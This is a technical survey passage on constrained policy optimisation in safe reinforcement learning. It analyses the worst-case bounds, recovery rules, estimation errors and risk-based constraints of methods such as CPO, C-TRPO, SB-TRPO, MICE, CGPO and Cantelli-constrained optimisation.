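C-TRPO's worst-case result comes from the same surrogate bound as CPO's. The KL divergence can use only the part of δ that the barrier term leaves, so

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ J_C(π_k) + a + √(2(δ − βB))·γε_C/(1 − γ)².

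Because a cannot exceed m, the first two terms on the right are at most b. The last term is the worst-case violation. It equals the one in CPO's Proposition 2 when B is zero and is smaller otherwise.

Milosevic and colleagues write 1/(1 − γ) where the formula above has 1/(1 − γ)². The difference is notational and does not make the bound tighter, because they multiply returns by 1 − γ, which removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from both sides. The conversion works only if the advantages in ε_C are not also multiplied by 1 − γ, but the paper's definitions do multiply them.

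The paper also says that for very large β the bound becomes J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ J_C(π_k), but this does not follow. A large β rules out steps that change the predicted cost, but steps that leave it unchanged can still use the whole of δ. In the two-parameter example, C-TRPO would take the step (0, 0.2), for which B = 0 and the error term is as large as CPO's.

A stronger theorem guarantees safety throughout training, but only in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the policy's weights move continuously along C-TRPO's gradient direction. In that limit, a policy that starts strictly inside the feasible set never leaves it. A second theorem shows that the return converges to the best feasible value. If several policies are optimal, the process converges to the one closest to the starting policy, as measured by the ideal divergence.

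Both theorems assume exact gradients, finitely many states and actions, and a parameterisation that can represent every policy without degenerate directions. A softmax table of action probabilities meets the last condition, but a typical neural network does not.

Continuous movement is safe because the barrier stiffens as the margin m shrinks. A finite step can cross the limit because it uses the stiffness at its starting point, where the margin is larger. Suppose a policy has one parameter, which raises reward and cost equally, with δ = 0.02 and β = 1. C-TRPO's quadratic approximation then proposes a step of √(0.04m/(m + 1)), which is longer than m when m is below about 0.038. The line search shortens the step but can check only the predicted cost. Milosevic and colleagues argue that the policy stays feasible if δ is small and the estimates are accurate enough. They do not say how small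 or how accurate, and they leave the analysis of finite samples to future work.

### The central path and C3PO

C-TRPO avoids the bias of a fixed barrier because its barrier affects the length and direction of steps, not the score of a policy. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, explain this through the central path, an idea from linear programming. Each barrier strength κ has a best policy, and as κ falls to zero, these policies trace a path through the interior of the feasible set to the constrained optimum. For the robot with a logarithmic barrier, the policies on this path satisfy J_C = 1.8 − κ. IPO with a fixed κ stops at one point on this path.

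In continuous time, C-TRPO follows such a path. After training time t, its policy is the one that maximises

J(π) − (1/t) × (divergence of π from the starting policy),

where the divergence includes the barrier. The weight 1/t fades by itself, so nobody has to schedule it.

The C3PO paper also argues that the path leads to better final policies. With a neural network, the boundary of the feasible set is curved, and a policy that reaches it early may get stuck at a poor local optimum there. The paper supports this with a schematic drawing and training curves that it describes as hand-picked, so the explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

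C3PO turns the idea into a penalty that works with PPO. While the policy is feasible, it maximises

G − κ max(0, a − wm),

where w is a fraction between 0 and 1. The penalty has the same shape as P3O's but starts when one update uses more than a share w of the remaining margin. The experiments use w = 0.05 and κ = 30. If κ is large enough for the penalty to be exact, each update uses at most 5% of the margin, so the margin takes about 14 updates to halve and 45 to fall by nine tenths. The starting point of the penalty recedes towards the limit as the policy approaches, and no permanent gap remains.

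The fixed share comes from the logarithmic barrier, φ(x) = −log x. Its surrogate term is −ln(1 − a/m) − a/m, where a is the predicted increase in cost and m is the margin. The term depends only on the ratio of a to m and becomes infinite at the cost limit. Capping it at 0.0013 allows a predicted increase of 5% of the margin, whatever the margin's size. The replacement is exact for predicted increases in cost, provided κ is at least the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. But the theorems cover only single updates and do not show how close a series of finite updates stays to the central path.

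When the policy is over the limit, m is negative and C3PO replaces wm with m. This gives the P3O objective, which penalises any policy that does not remove the whole excess. C3PO therefore needs no separate recovery step, unlike C-TRPO, whose divergence is undefined outside the feasible set.

### CPO's recovery step and C-TRPO's return threshold

CPO's recovery step minimises cost within the trust region and ignores reward. With the quadratic approximation, it is

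x = −√(2δ/s) · H⁻¹g_C, where s = g_C·H⁻¹g_C.

The recovery step lowers the predicted cost by √(2δs), the most the trust region allows. In the two-parameter example with an excess of 0.3, the step is (−0.2, 0), which also lowers the predicted reward by 0.2. This leaves an excess of 0.1, which a step inside the trust region can remove, so the next update can use CPO's ordinary rule.

This rule stalls if the cost gradient is zero while the policy is still infeasible, which can happen at a local minimum of the cost or when the sampled costs don't show which actions caused them. It can also destroy useful behaviour. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example with a cost limit of zero. In the first state, action a leads to the only reward and to a second state, where a may incur a cost and action b is safe. The best policy takes a, then b, and earns γ at no cost.

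Recovery lowers the cost by making the agent choose b more often and go to the second state less often. As long as some risk remains in that state, no later update makes the agent go there more often, because that would raise the cost. An agent that starts by going there half the time can therefore never earn more than half of the best return.

The argument depends on the agent never giving the risky action zero probability. Wagner and colleagues ensure this by putting the old policy first in the KL divergence, which makes the divergence infinite if the new policy drops an action. CPO puts the new policy first, so a policy stored as a table of probabilities could drop the action and escape the trap. A softmax network could not drop it, because its probabilities are always positive.

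C-TRPO uses the same cost-reducing step but continues it for longer. After a violation, it returns to reward only when

J_C(π_k) ≤ b_H, with b_H = 0.8b in the experiments.

If the limit is 25, a policy that exceeds it has to come down to 20 before C-TRPO considers reward again. The limit then returns to 25. Like a thermostat with two temperatures, C-TRPO uses two thresholds to avoid switching back and forth constantly. The lower threshold also moves the policy away from the region just inside the limit, where the barrier is so stiff that the policy can get stuck.

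The agent loses reward during the extra recovery steps. When Milosevic and colleagues added the threshold to CPO and C-TRPO, it reduced violations in both and slightly lowered C-TRPO's return. If the lowest cost return the agent can reach lies between 0.8b and b, the rule fails completely, because a policy that breaks the limit once never goes back to optimizing reward, even though feasible policies exist.

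A limit of zero is worse still, because the threshold is then also zero. With non-negative costs, no policy has a positive margin, so C-TRPO's barrier has no region where it can work. Wagner and colleagues ran CPO and C-TRPO with a zero limit on a task in which a simulated car drives in a circle. Both algorithms' updates were mostly at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed against it, which suggests that both spent much of training in recovery.

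### SB-TRPO requires a share of the possible reduction

SB-TRPO, the algorithm that Wagner and colleagues propose for zero-cost problems, has no separate recovery phase. Every update maximises reward subject to the trust region and

J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_k) − f · (J_C(π_k) − J_min),

where J_min is the lowest cost return in the trust region and f is a share between 0 and 1. With f = 1, the rule is CPO's for a zero limit, including its recovery step. With f = 0.75, the setting in the main experiments, the policy must achieve three quarters of the possible reduction and can use the remaining freedom for reward. In the two-state example, it can keep visiting the second state while it learns to take b there.

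For finite problems, Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal update drives the cost return to its minimum for any positive f. If f is also below 1, the reward return converges to the highest that any minimum-cost policy can achieve.

The practical version computes the best reward step, x_r, and the cost-reducing step, x_c, and mixes them as (1 − μ)x_r + μx_c. The weight is

μ = (g_C·x_r + fR)/(g_C·x_r + R), where R = √(2δs),

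or zero if the reward step already lowers the cost enough. In the two-parameter example with f = 0.75, the mixture is (−0.15, 0.021). It lowers the predicted reward by 0.129, against 0.2 for pure recovery. An exact solution would be (−0.15, 0.132), which loses only 0.018. Wagner and colleagues avoid the exact solution because it is numerically fragile for large networks, but in this case the mixture gives up most of the reward that the relaxed requirement was meant to save.

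The guarantee that a small enough step does not lower reward also requires that the cost-reducing step not lower reward. Here the cost-reducing step does lower reward, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The line search is also weaker than the rule, because it checks only that the surrogate cost has not risen, while the rule requires that cost to fall by a certain share.

SB-TRPO stops reducing cost when the estimated cost gradient is zero, and then follows reward alone. This is correct if cost is at its minimum, but wrong if the batch contained no costly event. The method also does not support a positive cost limit, because it keeps requiring cost reductions after the policy has become feasible. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation and are concerned with the safety of the final policy.

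### CSPO scales the correction to the slope

*CSPO* (2026) returns to the Lagrangian method and tries to make up for its delayed multiplier. For an excess c = J_C(π_k) − b, the shortest change in the weights that removes a fraction α of it, to first order, is

x = −αc · g_C/‖g_C‖².

With α = 0.3 and c = 0.3, the target excess for the next policy is 0.21. A steeper cost gradient gives a shorter step because a small change in the weights then has a large effect on cost.

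CSPO does not take this step directly. It adds a penalty, (α/2) max(0, z)²/‖g_C‖², to an ordinary Lagrangian loss and trains with PPO's clipped surrogates. Near the current policy, the total price per unit of cost is

λ + αc/‖g_C‖²,

so it rises as soon as the policy breaks the limit and drops back to λ when the policy is feasible again. The penalty is zero inside the limit, so it does not bias the solution as a fixed barrier does. For the same reason it cannot prevent the first violation.

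The correction can be too weak for small violations. In the two-parameter example, reward pushes the first parameter up with a strength of 1, while an excess of 0.3 adds only 0.09 to the weight on the cost when α = 0.3, so the cost keeps rising until the multiplier λ reaches 0.91. In general, the paper guarantees a decrease only when the excess is larger than roughly G_R·G_C/α, where G_R and G_C are upper bounds on the sizes of the reward and cost gradients. Below that level, CSPO relies on λ, which adjusts slowly.

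α therefore determines how much reward the agent gives up. The main experiments use 0.85 for locomotion, where violations tend to be sudden and large, and 0.3 for navigation. The paper also proposes setting α to the excess divided by b, capped at 1. This removes the need to tune α but makes the correction even weaker near the limit, because it then shrinks with the square of the excess.

When the slope is close to zero, dividing by its square makes the penalty very sensitive to small errors in the estimated gradient, so CSPO adds a small constant to the denominator and clips and smooths the result. CSPO is designed to make more cautious corrections where the slope is steep. On a simulated humanoid task, it took an average of 2.3 training epochs to become feasible again where the slope was low and 6.2 where it was high, with almost no loss of return in either case.

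## Allowing for errors in estimated costs

CPO's worst-case violation assumes exact values for the current cost return and cost advantages, but the algorithm estimates both from a batch of recorded steps. Let e_J be the amount by which the estimate of J_C(π_k) is too low, and e_A the amount by which the predicted change in cost is too low. An update that appears to meet the surrogate constraint then guarantees only

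J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + e_J + e_A + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1 − γ)².

A smaller trust region reduces the last term and usually e_A, but does not affect e_J. The later methods have the same gap. For example, Wagner and colleagues state that their theorem about single SB-TRPO updates assumes exact gradients.

### Too few episodes

Many benchmarks limit the total cost of an episode, often to 25 over 1,000 steps. A batch of 5,000 steps then contains only five episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the five-episode average is 20/√5 = 8.9. A policy with a true average cost of 30 would appear to meet the limit 29% of the time.

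The table shows how this improves with more data. The last column gives how far below 25 the estimate must be so that a policy over the limit passes at most 5% of the time, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

| Steps per update | Episodes | Standard error | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 8.9 | 14.7 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

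These margins are for a single update. To keep the total risk over 500 updates at 5%, each update may have a risk of only 0.01%. This raises the margin to 7.4 with 100 episodes and to 33 with five episodes, which is larger than the limit itself.

Cost estimates are also unreliable when costly events are rare. Wagner and colleagues trained with 20 episodes of 1,000 steps per update. If none of the 20 contains a costly event, the true chance of a costly episode could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The batch also gives a cost gradient of zero, which provides no information about which actions are dangerous. Wagner and colleagues suggest that sparse costs and noisy gradients partly explain why no method they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

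### Errors in the predicted change

Predicting how an update will change the cost depends on a critic, the network that estimates cost values. Errors do damage when the critic underestimates these values for dangerous states in particular. Underestimating them by the same amount in every state does little harm, because advantages depend on differences between values.

In the crossing example, the true cost values are 0.083 in state 0 and 0.174 in state 1. Suppose the critic estimates 0.083 for both, so crossing seems to add no cost. When p and q rise from 0.1 to 0.2, a surrogate built from one-step advantages predicts a cost increase of 0.083, compared with 0.158 using the correct values and a true increase of 0.223. The general version of the surrogate bound, which allows any function in place of the true values, still holds, but ε_C rises from 0.1 to 0.19 and the error term nearly doubles.

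Raising GAE's λ makes the advantages depend more on recorded costs and less on the critic, which reduces bias but adds variance. Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with GAE against a version that uses only recorded returns and no critic. When both required 75% of the possible cost reduction, the version without a critic was safer but earned less reward. Raising the requirement to 80% for the GAE version made the two roughly equal. They used the version without a critic in their main experiments because it needed less than a tenth of the computation.

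Importance weights matter less because the surrogate uses only one per step. When the warehouse robot moves from p = 0.2 to p = 0.3, the weights reduce the effective sample size by only about 6%. The exception is a state that the old policy rarely visits, where the trust region allows a large change. If in such a state the agent goes from being careless 10% of the time to always being careless, each recorded careless act has a weight of 10, and the batch may contain only one or two of them.

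A test of C-TRPO measured how much a noisy critic affects training by adding random noise to the cost values. The task was AntVelocity, in which a simulated four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. Cost regret rose with the amount of noise. The final return fell only slightly, at a noise standard deviation of 0.5, so the problem would have been hard to detect from the return alone.

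### Why optimisation favours underestimated costs

An unbiased cost estimate becomes biased when an algorithm uses it to choose a policy. Suppose ten candidate policies all have a true cost of 25, with independent estimates whose standard error is 8.9. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 11 on average. CPO evaluates all its candidates on one batch, so their errors are not independent, but a similar effect occurs because the update moves in directions where the errors in that batch make cost look low.

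Gao and colleagues argue that this bias is a major cause of violations in training. Their simplest case is Q-learning that minimises cost, where each update uses the lowest estimated cost among the next state's actions. Even if random errors in the estimates average zero, the lowest estimate is on average at or below the true minimum, and later updates pass any underestimate on to earlier states.

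For methods with a separate policy network, they adapt an argument from TD3, an algorithm that corrects the opposite bias in reward estimates. Let Q be the true cost and Q̂ the critic's estimate, and take a small step from the current policy to minimise each, which gives the policies π and π̂. Then

Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q(π) ≤ Q(π̂).

The outer inequalities hold because each policy minimises its own function. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not overestimate the cost of π on average. Under this assumption, optimisation preserves or worsens an existing underestimate, and creates one where the critic was right on average. The argument doesn't show that every critic underestimates the cost.

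Gao and colleagues also measured the bias for CPO and for PID Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method whose multiplier also responds to how fast the cost is changing. They compared each critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. Both critics' estimates were consistently too low on several tasks. Selection may not be the only cause, because CPO's critic predicts the cost of the current policy without taking a minimum over actions. Estimates would also be too low if the critic lagged behind a policy whose cost was rising.

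### MICE's correction and its theorem

MICE, the memory-based method that Gao and colleagues propose, stores compressed versions of states where the previous policy incurred a cost. For each new state s it finds the ten nearest stored states and adds to the cost of s

i(s) = β · √(Σ ξ/(ℓ² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001,

where ℓ is the distance to a stored state and β sets the strength. An exact match contributes 1 to the sum, while a state at distance 0.1 contributes only 0.09, so the correction is very local.

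MICE raises β when the critic underestimates costs and lowers it when the critic overestimates them, judging the error from recorded discounted costs. It also multiplies β by γ^n at the nth update. At γ = 0.99 this factor is below 0.01 by the 500th update, so the correction fades even if the critic still underestimates costs. The proof that the cost estimates converge to their correct values relies on this fading. It applies to finite problems where a table stores every value and the agent visits every state and action infinitely often.

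The violation theorem is CPO's with an extra term:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b − I + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where I is the expected discounted sum of the added costs under the new policy. This is a mistake. The constraint that MICE enforces uses the old policy's states, so the proof supports only the sum over those states. The two can differ a lot when the new policy visits dangerous states more often.

The crossing example gives a counterexample to the printed theorem. Let p and q rise from 0.1 to 0.2, let i be 4 in state 1 and zero in state 0, and set b = 3.55. The update meets the MICE constraint. The added costs sum to 3.3 under the old policy's visits and 6.1 under the new policy's. With δ equal to the actual KL divergence, the theorem gives an upper bound of 0.13 on the cost return, but the true cost return is 0.31. Using the old policy's visits gives a valid bound of 2.93.

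Because i depends only on the state, its average over the old policy's states is the same for every candidate policy. In theory, MICE is therefore CPO with a limit that the old data have lowered by a fixed amount, which does not help the algorithm choose between actions. The practical version does help it choose, because GAE also adds up later costs, so an action that leads towards a stored state gets a higher cost advantage. MICE's theorem, like CPO's, assumes exact costs, although the method is meant to correct inexact ones.

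Gao and colleagues ran six seeds of 10 million steps per task with a cost limit of 25. Adding the correction to CPO and to PID Lagrangian reduced violations in both cases, while returns stayed about the same or improved. On four running tasks with speed limits, the average cost stayed below the cost limit throughout training. The critic's bias also moved close to zero. Taking the higher of two separately trained cost critics, as TD3 takes the lower of two for rewards, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

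The correction worked better than simply adding a constant cost. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant is the same for every action, so the agent cannot learn from it which actions lead to danger.

Achiam and colleagues used a similar safety margin in CPO, called cost shaping, which adds a learned estimate of danger to each step's cost. It can supply a cost gradient even when a batch contains no accident, but the estimator must have learned from earlier accidents or near misses. Neither this margin nor MICE's is calculated from the number of episodes, although halving the batch raises the standard error by 41%.

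### When the limit applies to a whole episode

More data cannot fix a surrogate that predicts the wrong quantity. The theory concerns discounted cost, but a benchmark limit of 25 usually applies to the undiscounted total over an episode. In a 1,000-step episode with γ = 0.99, a total cost of 25 has a discounted value of 15.8 if it is spread evenly over the first 100 steps, and 0.002 if it is spread evenly over the last 100.

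Algorithms often measure the undiscounted total cost of an episode and then add a discounted prediction of the change. Suppose an update raises the expected cost of every step by 0.001 in a 1,000-step episode and does not affect which states the agent visits. The episode total rises by 1, but the surrogate multiplies 0.001 by 1/(1 − γ) = 100 and predicts a rise of 0.1.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, measured this failure on a deliberately simple task. An agent moves along a line for 100 steps, and its cost depends only on its position. They divided the error in the predicted change in cost by the size of the actual change. The usual advantage-based surrogate scored above 1, which is worse than predicting no change, since that would score 1.

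One remedy would be to keep the surrogate but use undiscounted values that depend on the time left in the episode. The performance-difference identity still holds, because its proof works for a finite sum without discounting, but the guarantee becomes much weaker. If the total variation is the same at every step, repeating the earlier derivation for T steps replaces the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² in the error term with T(T − 1). For T = 1,000 and the same ε_C, the new factor is about 50 times the discounted factor at γ = 0.99.

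Dai and colleagues instead differentiate the episode's total cost directly. Their method needs a differentiable simulator, meaning one that can compute how a small change in an action affects every later state. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the total cost with respect to the policy's weights, and the estimate for a change x in the weights is

J_C(θ_k + x) ≈ J_C(θ_k) + x·∇J_C(θ_k),

where J_C is now the undiscounted episode cost. The error is at most ½ω‖x‖², where ω is the largest curvature of J_C along the step. Their algorithm, CGPO, solves a problem like CPO's but limits ‖x‖² to a radius ρ, which gives

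J_C(θ_{k+1}) ≤ b + ½ωρ.

This worst-case violation shrinks in proportion to ρ and contains no discount factor. But nobody knows ω in advance, and it can grow with the length of the episode because an early change can alter every later state. The theorem also assumes that the measured cost and its gradient are exact. In practice, CGPO splits each run into windows of ten steps and uses a critic to estimate the cost after each window, so errors in the critic again affect the cost estimate.

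CGPO adjusts ρ after each update by checking its predictions. It compares the error in the predicted cost with the policy's distance from the limit, and also checks the predicted gain in reward. It multiplies ρ by 0.8 if either check fails and by 1.25 if both go well. This rule uses measured errors where the theorem would require ω.

On the line task, the simulator's gradients were much more accurate than gradients estimated from sampled costs and action probabilities. For one step size, the simulator's gradients had an average relative error of about 0.002 for runs of both 10 and 200 steps, while the sampled gradients had errors of 3.1 and 65. This comparison is somewhat harsh on the sampled gradients, because their formula multiplies by each run's total without the standard step of subtracting a baseline to reduce variance.

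The next table gives the percentage of updates near the limit that violated it by more than a small tolerance, averaged over five seeds. SHAC-Lag also uses a differentiable simulator, but handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Task | CGPO | CPO | CUP | SHAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4.0 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 46.3 |
| Reacher | 14.3 | 30.7 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.3 | – | 57.4 | 65.9 |
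| Ant | 6.4 | 24.6 | 29.8 | 57.5 |

CPO has no figure for HalfCheetah because it did not find the best feasible policy and so made too few updates near the limit. SHAC-Lag's results show that good gradients are not enough if the multiplier reacts late. CGPO's advantage over CPO is harder to attribute because the two methods differ in their horizon, source of gradients and trust region.

When no differentiable simulator is available, Dai and colleagues train a network to predict the next state, reward and cost, then differentiate through it. This worked on two tasks, but it required more computation and made the gradients less precise.

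### Guarantees with a stated probability

A guarantee based on finite data must include a probability of failure. We start with the easier problem of estimating the current policy's cost with at most a 0.01% chance of underestimating it by more than 5. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20 and their average is close to normally distributed, about 221 episodes are enough. If we know only that the standard deviation is at most 20 and that costs lie between 0 and 1,000, we need about 1,520 episodes by Bernstein's inequality. If we know only the range, we need about 184,000 by Hoeffding's inequality, which at 1,000 steps each is 184 million steps for one update.

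To certify the next policy, the algorithm must also bound the error in the predicted change. It cannot use the same data to choose the update and to test it independently, but it can split the batch, using one half to choose the policy and the other half to test it. The surrogate bound still contains ε_C, which samples cannot bound in states that the agent has never visited. If costs per step lie between 0 and 1, the only safe value without further assumptions is 1/(1 − γ), which makes the worst-case violation 140,000 at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01.

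In finite problems, an algorithm can allow for errors in estimated costs by keeping a confidence set, which contains every model of the environment consistent with the data, and running only policies that are feasible under all of these models. It must start with a policy already known to be safe.

Suppose that each step the warehouse robot takes in the aisle costs 1 only with some unknown probability h, so that J_C = 9ph, and the limit is again 1.8. The robot can safely start at p = 0.2, which is feasible even if h = 1. It then calculates an upper confidence limit for h and raises p to 0.2 divided by that limit. If half of its aisle steps turn out to be costly, Hoeffding's inequality with a 0.1% risk per check gives these values:

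| Aisle steps in the sample | Upper limit for h | Allowed p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

The best feasible value is 0.40. The robot approaches it from below, and the chance that any of the three increases breaks the limit is at most 0.3%. The robot gives up reward because its early policies are more cautious than necessary.

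An algorithm that uses confidence sets can still violate the limits during training. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* plans with the most favourable model in the set. With a stated probability, its algorithm finds a policy that is nearly optimal and meets the limits to within a small tolerance after a bounded number of episodes, but earlier policies may violate them. Planning for the least favourable model avoids these violations if a safe starting policy exists.

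The robot example has one unknown probability. In a general finite problem, the algorithm must visit every relevant combination of state and action enough times, and even a coarse version of CPO's four-legged robot has 10^40 such combinations. A guarantee at that scale has to assume something about states the agent has not seen, for example that similar states have similar costs. The guarantee's stated probability holds only if that assumption is true.

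## Limiting rare or worst costs instead of average cost

The cost return is an average over runs, so two policies with the same cost return can have very different worst runs. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that policy A costs 5 in half of its runs and 15 in the other half, one unit at a time. Policy B costs nothing in 99 runs out of 100 but has an accident that costs 1,000 in the remaining run. Both have a cost return of 10. With a limit of 10, both would be feasible under CPO, which would favor B if its reward return were slightly higher.

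Three other measures can differ between policies with the same average cost. Let C be the total cost of one run and α a chosen fraction of runs. The value at risk (VaR) is the smallest number that C exceeds with probability at most α, so limiting it to b means that at most a fraction α of runs cost more than b. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. A state-wise limit applies to the cost of each step.

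| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 99.5 |
| VaR, α = 10% | 15 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 15 | 100 |
| VaR, α = 0.5% | 15 | 1,000 |
| Largest cost of one step | 1 | 1,000 |

VaR can miss rare accidents completely. At α = 10%, policy B appears free of cost because its accidents have a probability below 10%. CVaR also accounts for how bad the accidents are. It is never lower than VaR, so a limit on CVaR also limits VaR.

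### A limit from the mean and standard deviation

CPO can enforce a VaR limit without new theory if we set the cost to 1 when a run's total cost exceeds b and 0 otherwise, and use α as the new cost limit. But only failed runs then give the agent a nonzero cost to learn from. If α is 2% and the policy fails in 1% of runs, a batch of 100 runs contains one failure on average. The standard error of the estimated failure rate is then about one percentage point, as large as the remaining margin.

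Tangri and Calliess (2026) replace the failure count with a condition on the mean and variance of C, using Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. They later retitled their paper from *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* and renamed the algorithm from VaR-CPO to Canary.

Let σ be the standard deviation of C. If C is at least t above its mean, then C − J_C + u is at least t + u for any u ≥ 0. Applying Markov's inequality to the square gives

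P(C − J_C ≥ t) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(t + u)².

The best choice is u = σ²/t, which reduces the right side to σ²/(σ² + t²). Setting t = b − J_C and requiring the result to be at most α gives the Cantelli constraint:

J_C + σ√((1 − α)/α) ≤ b.

For α = 10%, the square root is 3, so a policy with a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 needs a limit of at least 25. If its costs were normally distributed, a limit of 16.4 would be enough. Policy A also needs a limit of at least 25, even though its cost never exceeds 15.

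This is the best constraint possible from the mean and standard deviation alone. A policy that costs 25 in 10% of runs and 8.33 in the others also has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and 10% is the highest probability the inequality permits for reaching 25. Tangri and Calliess also apply the inequality to the lower tail to identify policies that certainly break the VaR limit. With b = 25 and σ = 5, the constraint accepts means up to 10, and every policy with a mean above 26.7 breaks the limit. Between those values, whether a policy meets the limit depends on the shape of its cost distribution.

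The algorithm uses a squared form of the constraint:

X = (1/α − 1)σ² − (b − J_C)² ≤ 0.

Squaring the difference between the mean and the limit removes its sign, so with b = 25 and σ = 5, means of 10 and 40 both satisfy this condition. The first version of the algorithm therefore switched to CPO's ordinary constraint whenever the mean reached b. The current version also requires J_C ≤ b in every update. If no policy in the trust region meets both conditions, the algorithm minimises X while keeping the predicted mean within the limit. If no policy there can keep the predicted mean within the limit, it minimises the mean.

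### Writing a squared cost as a sum over steps

CPO's surrogate works for expected sums of per-step costs, and a variance is not such a sum. The solution is to add the cost so far, y_t, to the state. The square of a run's total cost is then

C² = Σ_t γ^t (γ^t c_t² + 2y_t c_t), where y_t = Σ_{k<t} γ^k c_k.

For example, undiscounted costs of 1 and then 2 contribute 1² = 1 and 2² + 2 × 1 × 2 = 8, which add up to the squared total, 3² = 9. The state must also include the discount γ^t. The second moment M₂ = E[C²] is then an ordinary expected sum, with its own critic, advantages and surrogate.

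Adding y_t to the state also lets the agent become more careful as its accumulated cost approaches the limit. Whether a risky action is acceptable under a VaR limit depends on how much cost the run has already incurred, which the original state does not record.

Expanding the variance in X leaves one awkward term:

X = (1/α − 1)M₂ + 2bJ_C − J_C²/α − b².

Estimating the square of an expectation directly requires pairs of independent runs, because the square is not the expectation of any per-step cost. Tangri and Calliess instead square the mean's surrogate, which gives an update of the same form as CPO's.

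### The worst-case theorem and its size

The surrogate for X can be wrong in three places. CPO's bound covers the errors in M₂ and J_C. The error in J_C² is the difference of two squares, which factors into the error in J_C times a sum that ε_C limits. Together they give

X(π_{k+1}) ≤ √(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ)² · [(1/α − 1)ε₂ + 2bε_C + (2ε_C/α)(J_C(π_k) + ε_C/(1 − γ))],

where ε₂ is the largest average advantage for the squared cost and both maxima cover the enlarged state.

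X has units of cost squared, so its meaning is not obvious. In the example with b = 25 and a mean of 10, an X of 225 would weaken the guarantee from at most 10% of runs over the limit to at most 18%.

The theorem allows much more than that. Take γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, α = 10% and ε_C = 0.1, with the same mean and limit. Even if ε₂ were zero, the bound on X would be about 63,000. If each step costs between 0 and 1, X cannot exceed about 21,900 under any policy, so the theorem is uninformative here. The factors of 1/α loosen the bound further as the limit on failures becomes stricter.

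The experiments in the current version do not discount costs. With γ = 1, the bound is infinite, so the theorem cannot explain their results.

### Icy tiles and batteries

The first version of the paper tests the algorithm on a 4 × 4 grid called IcyLake. A tile of deep snow always costs 2. A tile of ice costs 0.5, plus 10 if the agent slips, which happens 10% of the time. Ice costs 1.5 on average, so minimising expected cost favours it. CPO and PPO settled on the shortest path with ice. VaR-CPO, which had to keep the 95th percentile of cost below 15, was the only method to switch entirely to snow. CPPO, a Lagrangian method with a CVaR constraint, met the limit on average but still had violations.

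This task suits the Cantelli constraint unusually well because its extra caution loses nothing here. Six tiles of snow always cost 12, while six tiles of ice cost 9 on average but more than 15 in 11% of runs. Any six-tile path with at least one tile of ice costs more than 15 in more than 5% of runs, so the exact VaR limit and the stricter Cantelli constraint choose the same path.

The second task, EcoAnt, gives a simulated four-legged robot a limited battery, which may run out in at most 10% of episodes. With a large battery, the initial policy was already safe, and VaR-CPO never drained the battery during training. With a small battery, VaR-CPO was the only method that controlled energy use while still earning a competitive reward. It outperformed CPO partly because it received the energy used at every step. CPO received only a single cost of 1 when the battery ran out, so it had to drain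 the battery before it could learn to avoid doing so.

Tangri and Calliess count the runs that contribute to each estimate. In a batch of N runs, a failure count uses only the runs over the limit, and CVaR uses about αN runs. The mean and second moment, which the Cantelli constraint relies on, use every run with a nonzero cost. Under assumptions that rule out very heavy tails, the squared relative error of each estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs it uses. If every run has some cost, such as energy use, then at α = 2% a batch of 100 runs provides about two runs for CVaR and 100 for the Cantelli constraint.

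The advantage disappears when most runs have zero cost. Policy B incurs a cost in only 1% of its runs, so 37% of batches of 100 runs contain no accident. In those batches, the estimated mean and standard deviation are both zero, and the policy would satisfy the Cantelli constraint at any positive limit.

### Conditional value at risk and data from older policies

Trust-region methods for CVaR also work with the first two moments. If C follows a normal distribution, its CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The constraint becomes

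J_C + k√(M₂ − J_C²) ≤ b,

and an algorithm can replace J_C and M₂ with their surrogates. Kim and Oh took this approach in OffTRC (2022), their trust-region method for CVaR with off-policy data. SDAC, which Kim, Lee and Oh introduced in 2023, constrains the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation for several costs at once.

The methods differ mainly in k. The table gives the limit each constraint requires for a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5.

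| Constraint | k at α = 10% | Limit needed | k at α = 2% | Limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, normal distribution | 1.28 | 16.4 | 2.05 | 20.3 |
| CVaR, normal distribution | 1.75 | 18.8 | 2.42 | 22.1 |
| Cantelli, any distribution | 3 | 25 | 7 | 45 |

The larger limit in the Cantelli constraint bounds CVaR as well as how often failures occur, for any distribution of C. CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs, which equals the mean of C after weighting those runs by 1/α and the others by zero. These weights have a standard deviation of √(1/α − 1), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality CVaR exceeds the mean by at most σ√(1/α − 1), which is exactly the Cantelli margin.

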